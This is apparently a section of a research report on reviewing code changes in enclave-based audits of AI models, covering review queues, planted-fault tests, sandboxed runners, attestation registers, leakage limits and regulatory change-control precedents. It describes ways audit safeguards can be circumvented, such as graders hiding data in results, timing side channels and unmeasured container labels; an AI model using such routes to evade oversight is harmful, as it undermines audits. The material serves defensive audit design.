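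A program that runs AI tests can be much smaller than Google's system, and a change to it is smaller still, so 85 days of technical work is not an estimate of the work needed to review an update. It does show the work that the parties can avoid by reviewing only the difference between two versions. They can safely do this only if somebody has read the old version properly. If the first approval covered code that nobody had inspected, as part of AVERI's did, carefully reading each later difference won't close that gap.

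### Review as a queue

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how fast changes arrive and how long each takes to inspect. Call the number of changes per working day L, and the working days of review per change S. Their product is the load, the share of the reviewers' time that the changes take up:

load = L × S

If the load is below 1, the average time from submission to approval is

mean time to approval = S / (1 − load)

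The formula follows from two observations. First, a new change waits for the changes ahead of it, N on average, and then for its own review, so its total time T is N × S + S days. Second, the average number of changes in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so N = L × T. Substituting gives T = L × S × T + S, and solving for T gives S / (1 − L × S). This assumes that changes arrive at random, that one team reviews them in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary widely around their average.

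Suppose the auditor submits 10 changes a week, or 2 per working day, and each needs 1.5 days of review. The load is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so there is three times as much work as the team can do. It finishes 5 / 1.5 = 3.3 reviews a week, and the backlog grows by about 6.7 changes every week. To keep up, the team would have to spend less than half a day on each change, and in practice a good deal less, because the wait grows steeply as the load nears 1:

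| Review time per change (days) | Load at 2 changes a day | Mean time to approval (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 or more | no limit |

The figure of 1.5 days per review is an illustration, since nobody has published a measured one. The wait depends as much on how often changes arrive. A single settled test, such as Terminal-Bench, changes so rarely that a review of 1.5 days causes no queue. The roughly weekly versions of Inspect Evals give a load of 0.28 and an average wait of 2.1 days. Adopting every release of Inspect, about one every second working day, would raise the load to 0.75 and the average wait to six days. These releases bundle many edits, so a real review of one might take longer than 1.5 days.

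An auditor could plausibly make ten changes a week when first connecting a test to a new model and finding out what breaks. The choice between running unread code and running old tests is therefore hardest during an audit, because between audits there is usually time to read the changes.

Joint review takes longer than a single queue because each change has to pass two teams. If the developer's reviewers take 0.4 days and the auditor's own security reviewers then take another 0.4, a change spends an average of 2 days in each queue, or 4 in all. The two teams can review at the same time, but then the auditor's team puts effort into changes that the developer later refuses.

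Refusals also add to the load. At 2 changes a day and 0.4 days of review each, the load is 0.8. If reviewers send back one in five of the changes they review, and each returns corrected for another review, they have to do 2.5 reviews a day (2 divided by the approval rate of 0.8). The load rises to 1, and the queue never settles. The team can keep up only while it approves more than four in five, so reviewers who start to find more faults will see their backlog grow, and the quickest way to shrink it is to review less carefully.

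The parties could keep up without reading less carefully. With a load of 3, they could hire more reviewers, though they would need at least four teams, each able to read the same code. They could also review each week's changes as one batch. Suppose that 1.25 of the 1.5 days go to fixed work such as rebuilding the software, checking the hash and getting signatures, and only 0.25 to reading. A batch of ten then takes 1.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.75 days, which fits into a week. However, an urgent correction has to wait with the rest, and one bad change can hold up nine good ones. If most of the 1.5 days is reading, batching saves very little time.

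### How long auditors get

Auditors who test a model before its release have a fixed window, and waiting for approval of a change leaves them less time for testing. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, says that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. That has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. The Code also calls for evaluators to have the engineering support to fix software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is, which implies that tests will change during the window.

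Actual windows have mostly been shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the windows that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. Many tests also have no published duration. The last column below shows how many back-to-back 1.5-day reviews would fit into each window if nobody did any testing.

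| Model | Evaluator | Window | Reviews that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 4 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | 10 |
| EU code's guideline | any | 20 working days | 13 |

An auditor who submitted 10 changes a week for the full 20 days would have 13 of the 40 approved by the end, with the other 27 still waiting. In a three-day audit, two corrections would take up all the time.

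Some companies allow more time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected companies' own reports of the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before a release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks, Google DeepMind three to five, and xAI more than five.

An auditor that runs out of time can also decline to give a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Declining is more honest than reporting a result from a test the auditor no longer trusts, but it leaves the regulator without an assessment. Governments can also prevent testing before release. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release,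 but it dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Longer engagements are starting to appear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is too late, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. If enclave audits also ran longer, a burst of changes would no longer ruin the result, because reviewers could clear the backlog in quieter weeks afterward. But if the load stayed above 1, with changes arriving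 faster than reviewers could check them, the backlog would still overwhelm them, though it would take longer.

### What happens when reviewers hurry

When there are too many changes to review in the time available, reviewers have to spend less time on each one, and research on ordinary software gives some idea of what they miss. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed records from a training course in which programmers logged their time and their mistakes. Programmers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in their code. They were checking their own short programs, which is easier than reading a stranger's, so an outside reviewer might need to go even slower.

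Cohen (2006), in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. It is less certain that speed was the cause, since people may read faster when the code is clean. Cohen's company also sold code review software. The two studies agree well enough to use as a rough guide. At 200 lines an hour and six hours of reading a day, reviewers can read 600 lines in half a day. In the example above, they could keep up only if the average change, with everything it affected, was shorter than that.

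Even a careful approver may add little if they aren't closely involved in the work. DORA, a research programme, surveys software teams. Its report *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* found that teams were 2.6 times as likely to be among the slowest and least reliable if a manager or a committee outside the team had to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that these teams' changes failed less often. DORA recommends review by colleagues during development, supported by automated tests.

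Enclave audits still need outside approval, despite DORA's finding. DORA's surveys rely on self-reports, and slow companies may be the ones that set up committees. More importantly, DORA counted changes that broke a service, whereas joint review is meant to stop a change that works but also copies the model's weights or the test questions. A colleague of the change's author is the wrong person to catch that. The finding does apply to how the outsider is involved. A committee that sees a description of the change a week later is likely to delay it without improving it, but an engineer from the other side who reads the code as it develops has some chance of finding a fault.

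### How to measure rubber-stamping

The attestation is the same whether an approval was careful or careless, so the regulator needs other evidence. The approval system already records some of it, including when each request was submitted, when it was approved and which lines changed. If a reviewer approved 1,200 changed lines after 20 minutes, the reading speed was 3,600 lines an hour, about eight times the rate at which Cohen's reviewers began to miss things. This measure works best for large changes. It is of little use for a one-line change that takes a day to think through, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the page open without reading it.

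The refusal rate is harder to interpret. A reviewer who has never refused anything may not be reading, or the submissions may all have been good. If 5% of changes contain a fault worth refusing, even a perfect reviewer has a 0.95^40, or about 13%, chance of refusing none of 40 changes. A long record without a single question or comment is more suspicious. NCC Group's consultants found something in every project they examined, even though Google's engineers were careful.

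Planted faults test reviewers directly. The regulator, or someone else independent of both sides, writes a change with a hidden flaw, such as a grader that writes part of its input to a log file that leaves the enclave. The change goes into the queue like any other, and the regulator records whether the reviewers catch the flaw. Because an approved change may receive the real weights, the flaw must be harmless, or the regulator must withdraw the change before key release. A waiting period after approval would leave time to withdraw it.

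Planting enough faults to measure a reviewer's miss rate is difficult. If a reviewer misses a proportion m of faults, the chance of catching all n planted ones is (1 − m)^n. At 95% confidence, a reviewer who caught every one could therefore still have a miss rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 53% for 4 planted faults and 9.5% for 30. Adding 30 false changes to an audit with 40 real ones would raise the reviewers' load by three quarters, which is hardly practical. A regulator would have to pool results over many audits, and would then know more about the reviewing organisation than about any single approval.

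Planted faults may also help reviewers read more attentively. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading code is a different skill, but someone who has approved hundreds of honest changes has a similar reason to stop expecting a dishonest one.

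### Automated reviewers and machine-checked proofs

Software can read a change in minutes, so automated review would remove almost all of the reviewers' work if its judgement were good enough. The EU code already allows automated review. To protect unreleased weights, companies that sign the code must have a security team thoroughly review any software interface that can reach the weights, run automated security review to the highest standard they use for other sensitive code, or do both.

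There is direct evidence that AI models can find faults that people miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to criticise code, partly on bugs that people had planted. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review the same kind of code. It also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with the model made fewer of these false reports than the model alone. Models have improved much since, so the exact figures are out of date. False reports still matter for a queue, because somebody has to read each one, and too many can use up the time the model was meant to save.

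An automated reviewer is also much easier to test than a human one. If each test starts afresh, it does not tire or learn to recognise planted faults, so a regulator can give it 300 of them in an afternoon. If it catches them all, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. No realistic test of a human team could establish a rate that low.

That figure would hold only for faults like the planted ones. An opponent who can use the same reviewer can try disguised leaks until one passes, then submit that one. Each side would therefore have to keep its reviewing model, or at least that model's instructions, secret from the other. The auditor also has a problem if the best available reviewer comes from the company whose model is under audit. Using two different models, each chosen separately by one side, would reduce both problems, since a leak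 would have to get past both models.

A reviewer may also have to decide whether a change makes the test better. This takes research judgement, at which AI models have done worse. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Choosing between research proposals is a more open task than checking a corrected grader, and 92 pairs leave a margin of error of about 10 points. Still, the results suggest that AI models can take over much of the search for leaks before they should be allowed to decide whether a new set of questions is a fair replacement for the old one.

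For some properties, a machine-checked proof would remove the need to judge the code. The parties write down a precise statement, such as "nothing leaves the enclave except one number per test". A programmer or an AI model then writes a proof that the program satisfies it, and a small checking program verifies every step. Both sides have to read the statement and trust the checker, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

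When code changes, its old proof may no longer apply. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported how much work it took to update the proof for a small operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, which they had proved correct by hand over several years. One simple feature took a day to design and write, and repairing the proof took just under a week. A larger set of features that affected many parts of the kernel took several months to build, and proving the kernel correct again took one and a half to two years of one person's work. If proofs of audit code took this long to repair, requiring them would lengthen the queue of changes awaiting review.

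AI models can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the hand-written kernel is a poor guide to how much work a repair would take today. If a model can repair the proof overnight and the statement being proved stays the same between versions, people approving an update only need to run the checker and confirm that nobody has altered the statement. That could reduce S to minutes without anybody approving an update they haven't verified.

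Such a proof could cover only the properties of an audit that the parties can state precisely. "Only one number leaves" concerns data flow, and a proof of it would protect the weights from a hostile grader, except for what can be inferred from the number itself or from side channels such as timing. "The grader marks answers correctly" is much harder to specify, because for many tests a correct answer is simply one that the auditor's experts would accept. If a grader rejects "12.0" where the key has "12", the developer could have proof that the corrected version leaks nothing, but would still need a person to judge whether it marks fairly.

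## Separating the code that rarely changes from the tests that often do

If a separate program controls what leaves the enclave, a guarantee such as "only one number leaves the enclave" still holds when the auditor replaces the grader. This program, the runner, is part of the enclave image, and both sides approve it once. It loads and executes an evaluation package containing the prompts, tasks, graders and agent software. The auditor can change this package as often as necessary.

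### What the runner does with a new package

1. The developer and the auditor read the runner's source code, build it themselves and check that they get the same image hash. Each enters that hash in its own key policy.
2. The enclave boots the runner and attests to its hash. The developer's key service finds a match and releases the key to the weights.
3. The auditor uploads a package, encrypted to the enclave's key. The runner computes one hash for the prompts, another for the grader and another for the agent software.
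4. The runner starts the package in a sandbox that has no network connection and no access to the weights. The package can only send prompts to the model and receive its answers.
5. The package returns a result. The runner checks that it has the agreed form and size, such as 20 pass/fail marks, and discards it if it does not.
6. The runner combines the result with the package's hashes, obtains an attestation that covers both, releases them and shuts the enclave down.

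Correcting the grader that rejects "12.0" would now change only the grader's hash, so the audit can continue within minutes.

The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues works in roughly this way, but separate hashes also let a regulator see which part of the package has changed. The runner can enforce the distinction between code and data if it only reads the data and never executes it. This takes care, because a file of prompts saved in some common formats, such as Python's pickle, can run commands when a program opens it.

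The runner reduces review work only if it seldom changes, so code that changes often should stay out of it. The evaluation framework Inspect, for example, changes every few days, so it belongs in the test package. The code that runs the model is harder to place, because it may change with each new model and the developer may want to keep it secret. If it stays outside the runner, the developer has its own changing package, and the auditor needs protection from that package too.

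### A sealed framework that announces each update

*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) develops an early version of this design for a different purpose. Its example is a company that backs up people's secret keys by splitting each key across several servers. Users want to know what code the servers run, even if an attacker has taken over the company's accounts. They could know this if the company put its code directly into the enclaves, but the company could then never fix a bug.

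Dauterman and colleagues instead put a small general-purpose framework into each enclave, together with the company's public key. An update must carry a signature that matches this key. Before running the new code, the framework sends users the code's hash and adds it to a log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. The framework does this itself because malicious code might skip these steps. It then runs the new code in a sandbox so that the code cannot tamper with the framework or the log.

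In their prototype, a signing task took 10.2 milliseconds without protection, 14.9 in the sandbox, and 15.8 in the sandbox inside an AWS enclave. The sandbox added 46% to the running time, and the enclave added another 6%. This overhead would slow an AI audit much less, because the model does most of the computing and can run outside the package's sandbox. If grading takes 2% of the running time, a 46% increase in grading time lengthens the whole run by about 1%.

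The framework provides notice of an update but does not require consent. Users of a backup service can stop trusting it after a bad update, whereas a developer cannot recall weights that have leaked. Dauterman and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers only limited protection when the party sending the updates is the attacker, because a backdoor can be very hard to find. For highly sensitive uses, they suggest the company might give up the ability to send updates. An audit cannot do that without freezing the test, so the developer has to rely on the sandbox and the limits on output.

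The log would still be useful to a regulator. If an auditor ran five versions of a test in one week and reported one score, the log would contain five hashes. The log would have to be stored outside the enclave, which loses its data when it shuts down. Dauterman and colleagues expect the company to publish its code so that outsiders can compare it with the hashes. An auditor cannot publish a secret grader but could give each version to the regulator.

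### Hidden code that may call only listed functions

The sandbox protects the developer from the auditor's package, but the auditor worries that the developer's code for running the model might copy the questions. That code may be a trade secret, so the auditor cannot simply read it.

Trask and colleagues observe that a secret program consists of smaller functions, and those of still smaller ones, down to operations everyone knows, such as adding or multiplying two arrays of numbers. The secret is which operations the model uses and in what order. OpenMined's syft-restrict tool, which works with PySyft, therefore lets a party black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list can include an array addition from PyTorch, a public machine-learning library, but not a function that opens a network connection. The other party receives the code with those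 parts blacked out and an attestation that they passed the check. An auditor can hide a grading method in the same way.

When the developer changes a hidden part, software can repeat the check in seconds, and the auditor needs to read only the changes to the visible parts. PySyft still requires both parties to approve each submission, so this shortens reviews but doesn't reduce their number.

Someone also has to review the functions on the list. A function for saving an array may look harmless but can write to a disk outside the enclave, and a new version of PyTorch may change what a listed function does. The list also does not limit what the hidden code computes with those functions. A hidden grader could use only arithmetic and still encode part of the model's answer in its pass/fail marks.

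Google could not use the check for all of its code in the 2026 pilot because some of the functions were proprietary. This problem is likely to be common, since companies write their own low-level functions to make models run faster, and public libraries do not contain those functions.

Checking which outside services a program can reach is simpler than checking every function it calls. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) does this with WebAssembly, a program format that runs in a sandbox and can reach only the outside services it declares as imports. The parties first agree on a manifest listing the participants, their programs, the imports each program may use and who receives each output. The enclave locks and signs the manifest. It holds each submitted program in quarantine, compares its imports with the manifest and discards the program if they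 do not match.

The check they describe examines a program's imports, not its hash, so an auditor could submit a corrected grader under the old manifest if it needed no new imports. For an audit, the enclave would also have to record the grader's hash so that the regulator could tell which version produced the score.

The sandbox is fast enough for grading but unattractive for running the model. On a small image-recognition task, Thijsman and colleagues measured 2.40 seconds for an ordinary program and 2.70 for the WebAssembly version. The ordinary program took 1.28 seconds with faster, less exact arithmetic, which WebAssembly does not allow. WebAssembly also works best with languages such as Rust and C. Much evaluation code, including Inspect, is in Python, so auditors might have to rewrite their graders.

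### Separate measurements for the operating system and the application

An image hash that covers everything changes when anything does. dstack, an open-source system from the company Phala Network, uses the separate measurement registers in Intel's newer enclaves to avoid this. Its developers describe the design in a 2025 paper, Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*. Each stage of the start-up measures the next one before handing over control:

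| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD | the firmware that starts the virtual machine |
| RTMR0 | the virtual machine's hardware settings |
| RTMR1 | the operating-system kernel |
| RTMR2 | the root filesystem, with the system's tools and libraries |
| RTMR3 | the application and its identifiers |

Software can add to an RTMR register but cannot reset it. Each addition combines the old value with the new item:

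new value = hash(old value, hash of the new item)

The final value of RTMR3 depends on every item recorded in it and on their order. The enclave supplies a log of these items, which a verifier can replay to check that it produces the attested value. A key policy can require exact values for the first four registers and a separately approved application in RTMR3.

Zhou and colleagues argue that reviewers need to read only the application's code, because the operating system is public, has a reproducible build and is the same for every user. dstack's key service gives an application its secrets only if the application's hash is on a blockchain list, and designated people sign additions to that list.

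An audit could put the runner in the application layer and have it add each package's hash to RTMR3 when it loads the package. If the runner obtains the key to the weights before it loads the package, the developer's key service cannot take the package into account. Loading the package first would let the developer refuse an unfamiliar hash, but would also bring back the approval that the design was meant to avoid.

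Two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity (2025) reviewed parts of dstack for Phala between 26 May and 13 June 2025, and the firm recommended further audits of other components. Nearly three weeks of work by two people is a lot for one audit of an AI model, but little if many such audits share the same operating system.

zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found several ways for the application to change without any change in the measurement. An application's configuration file names the software containers to run, and dstack hashed that file. But the file could refer to a container by a label such as "latest", and whoever controlled the online store of containers could replace the software behind the label. The enclave would run the new software and produce the same attestation. Phala agreed to require production users to name each container by its hash.

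The demonstration key service had a different fault. Although the measurement correctly recorded changes to an application's configuration, the service released the application's keys without checking the hash of the updated configuration. A malicious host could therefore add a start-up script that read the secrets. Phala expanded its documentation to cover the case.

The measurement also omitted two configuration files, and Phala responded by documenting why it considered measuring them unnecessary. That may be reasonable for most applications, but not for an AI test that keeps its sampling temperature or time limit in an unmeasured file.

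### Attested stages that the parties can reuse

Even with the image split, the audit is still one long computation, from loading the model to publishing the score. *Cove* (2026), a framework for audits between parties that do not trust each other, divides this computation into stages, each of which produces its own attestation. According to its abstract, earlier systems build a custom protocol for each type of audit and must re-establish the chain of trust whenever the parties, their secret files or their assumptions change. Cove instead supplies reusable building blocks. Its open-source version runs on dstack, and its developers have demonstrated a complete confidential benchmark with it.

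For example, a benchmark could run in three stages, each in its own enclave. The first shrinks the model and attests that the small version came from the large one. The second puts the questions to the small model, encrypts the answers and attests to their hash. The third grades the answers. If the auditor corrects the grader, only the grading has to run again, and the developer does not need to release the weights again.

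The verifier has to check that the hash of the answers given to the grader equals the hash of the answers from the model stage. Otherwise, someone could have substituted better answers. Every stage also depends on the layer below, so a fault in dstack of the kind zkSecurity found would affect all the stages built on it, however carefully the parties had approved each one.

### How much a result can leak

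A program with no network access can still send information out, but only through its result. Thijsman and colleagues point out that their sandbox controls which outputs exist but not what they mean, so a malicious program could hide secrets in a permitted output. They leave output filters to future work.

The size of the result limits the damage. If a result can take N different values, it can carry at most log₂ N bits. A single pass/fail verdict has two possible values and carries one bit. A list of 20 pass/fail marks has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible values and carries 20 bits. Repeated runs add up:

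maximum leak = number of runs × log₂ N

| What leaves the enclave | Bits per run | Bits in 52 weekly runs |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 | 52 |
| Number of tasks passed, out of 20 | 4.4 | 228 |
| Score from 0.0 to 100.0 | 10.0 | 518 |
| Pass/fail for each of 20 tasks | 20 | 1,040 |
| 1,000 characters of plain text | 7,000 | 364,000 |

A malicious grader could not steal a model through a result limited to 20 bits a week. Even an 8-billion-parameter model with 4 bits per weight contains 32 billion bits, which would take about 31 million years to copy at that rate.

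Smaller secrets are less safe. At 20 bits a week, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in seven weeks, and the number of layers in a model, which companies often keep secret, could leak in a single run. The runner must therefore also limit what the grader can see. A grader that receives only the model's answers can leak information about those answers but cannot access the keys or the weights.

The calculation assumes that an outsider can observe only the result. If a job can finish at any point within an hour and the machine's owner can see the finish time to the second, the timing can reveal up to another 11.8 bits (log₂ 3,600), far more than a verdict does. The runner can prevent this by always releasing the result at a fixed time. Error messages and logs are also outputs, and designers may overlook them. zkSecurity found that dstack by default let the host read whatever an application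 printed to its logs, and Phala planned to switch this off in production images.

The number of runs needs a limit too. An auditor who reruns a 20-task test 50 times while debugging receives up to 1,000 bits in one audit. The enclave keeps no state between runs, so it cannot count them. The developer's key service can, provided the runner accepts only one package for each release of the key.

Tight limits on output make a bad test harder to notice. Someone who sees only "fail" cannot discover that the grader wrongly rejected "12.0", but someone who reads the answers can, as AVERI's staff could when they marked Flash-Lite's answers themselves. One solution is to send the auditor the full answers, encrypted so that the developer cannot read them. This reveals little about a released model, because customers can already see its answers to whatever they ask. The developer may reasonably object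 if the model is unreleased or has dangerous abilities.

### Who still has to read what

The amount of reading depends on which part has changed:

| What changed | Developer's review | Auditor's review |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | All of the change | All of the change |
| Form or size of the result | All of the change | All of the change |
| Prompts and answer key | None | Its own checks |
| Grader that sees only answers | None, if the developer accepts the possible leak | Its own checks |
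| Agent software | Any new tools or network access | Its own checks |
| Developer's code for running the model | Its own checks | Visible parts and the list of permitted functions |

The developer does not need to review prompts, because the runner treats them as text for the model, but prompts can still exploit faults in the runner. For example, a damaged image in a visual test might trigger a bug in the program that decodes it. The parts of the runner that read the auditor's files therefore deserve the most careful inspection.

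For a new grader, the developer has to decide how many bits it is willing to risk leaking. It could sensibly accept graders without reading them if the result is one verdict a week, but it would have to read every version if the result includes free text.

This arrangement removes the developer's security review, and with it the developer's chance to find mistakes. The regulator, or an expert it appoints, would have to read the changes to judge whether the test was still fair, but could do so after the run to avoid delaying the audit.

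### Where the separation breaks down

Tests of agents are the hardest to confine. An agent may need to install software, search the web or attack a practice server. Network access makes the limit on results almost meaningless, because a single web address of 200 characters can carry about 1,400 bits and an agent may visit hundreds of addresses.

*Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) includes in the measured image a filter for traffic between enclaves, so that attestation covers the filter too. This suits a test that needs a second machine, such as a practice target, in another enclave. It doesn't help much if the agent needs the open internet, because a filter that allows a website also allows whatever the agent writes in its requests to that site. The auditor can instead copy the necessary pages and software into the package. The copies will go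 out of date, but replacing them changes only data, so the developer need not review the change as long as any copied software runs only inside the sandbox.

Relying on one runner also concentrates the risk, because a flaw in the sandbox exposes the model to every package the runner loads, including packages whose code nobody at the developer has read. With joint review of every version, a malicious package would have to get past a reviewer as well as the sandbox.

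PySyft itself had a flaw of this kind. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-546* (2026), an entry in a public database of software faults, reports that versions up to 0.9.5 ran users' approved code inside the server's own process, without proper isolation. Anyone who got a malicious function approved could take over the server. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) dates the disclosure to 12 May, about two months before the pilot with Google, which used version 0.10. Neither notice lists that version as affected. In the older versions, the reviewers' reading was the only barrier, so approving code without reading it could have given its author control of the server.

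### What the separation does to the queue

In the last section's example, one team had 10 changes a week to review, at 1.5 days each, which was three times as much work as it could do. Suppose that 7 of the 10 change only data, such as prompts and answer keys, and go through without review. The other 3 a week come to 0.6 per working day, so the load falls from 3 to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The team can now keep up, but the average time to approval for a reviewed change is still 1.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 15 working days, three quarters of the 20 working days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code.

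| Changes per week that need no review | Load | Mean time to approval (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 1.2 | no limit |
| 7 of 10 | 0.9 | 15 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.6 | 3.75 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The figure for 7 of 10 is also sensitive to review time. New questions are quick to check, so the remaining changes are probably harder than average. If their average review time rises from 1.5 eight-hour days to 1.67, an increase of only about 80 minutes, the load reaches 1 and the queue again grows without limit.

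If one more change a week went in without review, the wait would fall from 15 days to less than 4. The obvious candidates are new graders and small corrections to existing ones, which the developer could allow without review if it trusted the sandbox and accepted the risk of a leak.

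## Approving kinds of change in advance

New graders and small grader corrections could skip the developer's review because the sandbox prevents graders from accessing the model's weights. But a bad correction could still make the test unfair. To guard against that, the parties can agree on an advance change plan that lists which kinds of change may go ahead, which automatic check each must pass and what record must be kept. Any other change needs joint review. This way, the parties review each rule once instead of every change it covers.

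For the grader that rejects "12.0" where the key has "12", the rule might allow changes to how it compares numbers, as long as the new grader still agrees with human markers on 1,000 saved answers. The auditor corrects the line, the runner tries the new grader on the saved answers, and the audit continues if it passes.

Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and voting machines have a similar problem. They approve one version of a product, and the maker keeps changing its software.

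### Planned changes to medical software

In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. That suits AI software badly, because its makers retrain it as new data comes in. A company can therefore include a predetermined change control plan in its application. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan together, the company can make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a non-binding guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain:

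- a description of each planned change, limited to a few specific changes that the company can test;
- a protocol for each change, covering how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it against a pass mark set in advance, and release the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

If a change fails its test, the company records the failure and leaves the change out. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

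The guidance illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices. One is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained monitor turns out to predict emergencies before they start, the company must apply again before it can claim this, even though the change is an improvement, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, a company makes the change it planned to its ventilator software, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. It must also submit a new application.

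If a company departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction. No such law enforces an audit plan, but the enclave can block a package that fails its check.

Companies were slow to adopt these plans. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 such devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. The final guidance came out only in December of that year, so the share may have risen since. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to the device that needed no new application. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original, and its developers also compared its results for subgroups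 of patients with those of the previous version.

An auditor cannot specify next month's bugs as precisely as a device maker can specify its planned retraining. But the same kinds of fault recur in public tests, so a plan can cover those kinds in advance.

### Who decides that a change is minor

The FDA approves planned changes before the company makes them, whereas vehicle manufacturers judge each update themselves under *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says it is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software complies with the official approval of that vehicle type and continues to do so, even when the manufacturer adds functions to cars already on the road.

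To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer needs a management system for software updates. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension. The certification company UL Solutions explains that an identification number represents the software relevant to the approval. This number works rather like the separate hashes for prompts, grader and agent software in an evaluation package. The manufacturer must also be able to restore the previous software if an update fails.

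If a manufacturer wrongly treats an update as minor, the authorities may find out only afterwards. The brake-system maker Haldex's *What is R156?* lists market surveillance, recalls and periodic inspections among the occasions when manufacturers must produce their records. Checking afterwards would also work for a faulty grader if the auditor has saved the model's answers, but it would not work for a change that leaks the model's weights.

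The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems and allows a minor, or "de minimis", change to a certified system without a new round of certification. Before 2019 it applied this category mainly to hardware, and treated any change that needed laboratory testing as a full modification. The EAC's notice *NOC 19-01* (15 November 2019) extended the category to software, citing cybersecurity threats and changing local requirements. To qualify, a software change must affect only one discrete component, leave the counting logic and accuracy unchanged, and not harm security or accessibility. A laboratory must also be able to check it in less than about 100 hours. The laboratory then endorses the change and records the new hashes, and the EAC must approve each change in writing before anyone puts it into use.

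The EAC has approved many changes this way, and its public list, *Engineering Change Orders* (2024), has more than 120 entries. But each change still waits for a decision, so the procedure speeds up review without approving changes in advance. In July 2026 the EAC took six working days to approve a change that the manufacturer Hart InterCivic had made because of a discontinued item (spumphrey, 2026, *HRT-01764*). At that pace, an auditor with three working days to test a model, as the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6, would run out of time before getting an answer.

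In 2020, shortly before early voting was due to start, Georgia counties installed a fix on their voting machines without waiting for the written approval that the EAC's rules require. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Curling et al v. Raffensperger et al* (2020), two counties discovered in late September that their new touchscreens sometimes failed to show the second column of a ballot with 20 Senate candidates. The manufacturer, Dominion, wrote a fix, and within days the state began sending it to counties for more than 30,000 machines. Dominion applied to the EAC on 5 October and received a one-sentence approval on 9 October, after the counties had installed the fix across the state. Early voting was due to start on 12 October.

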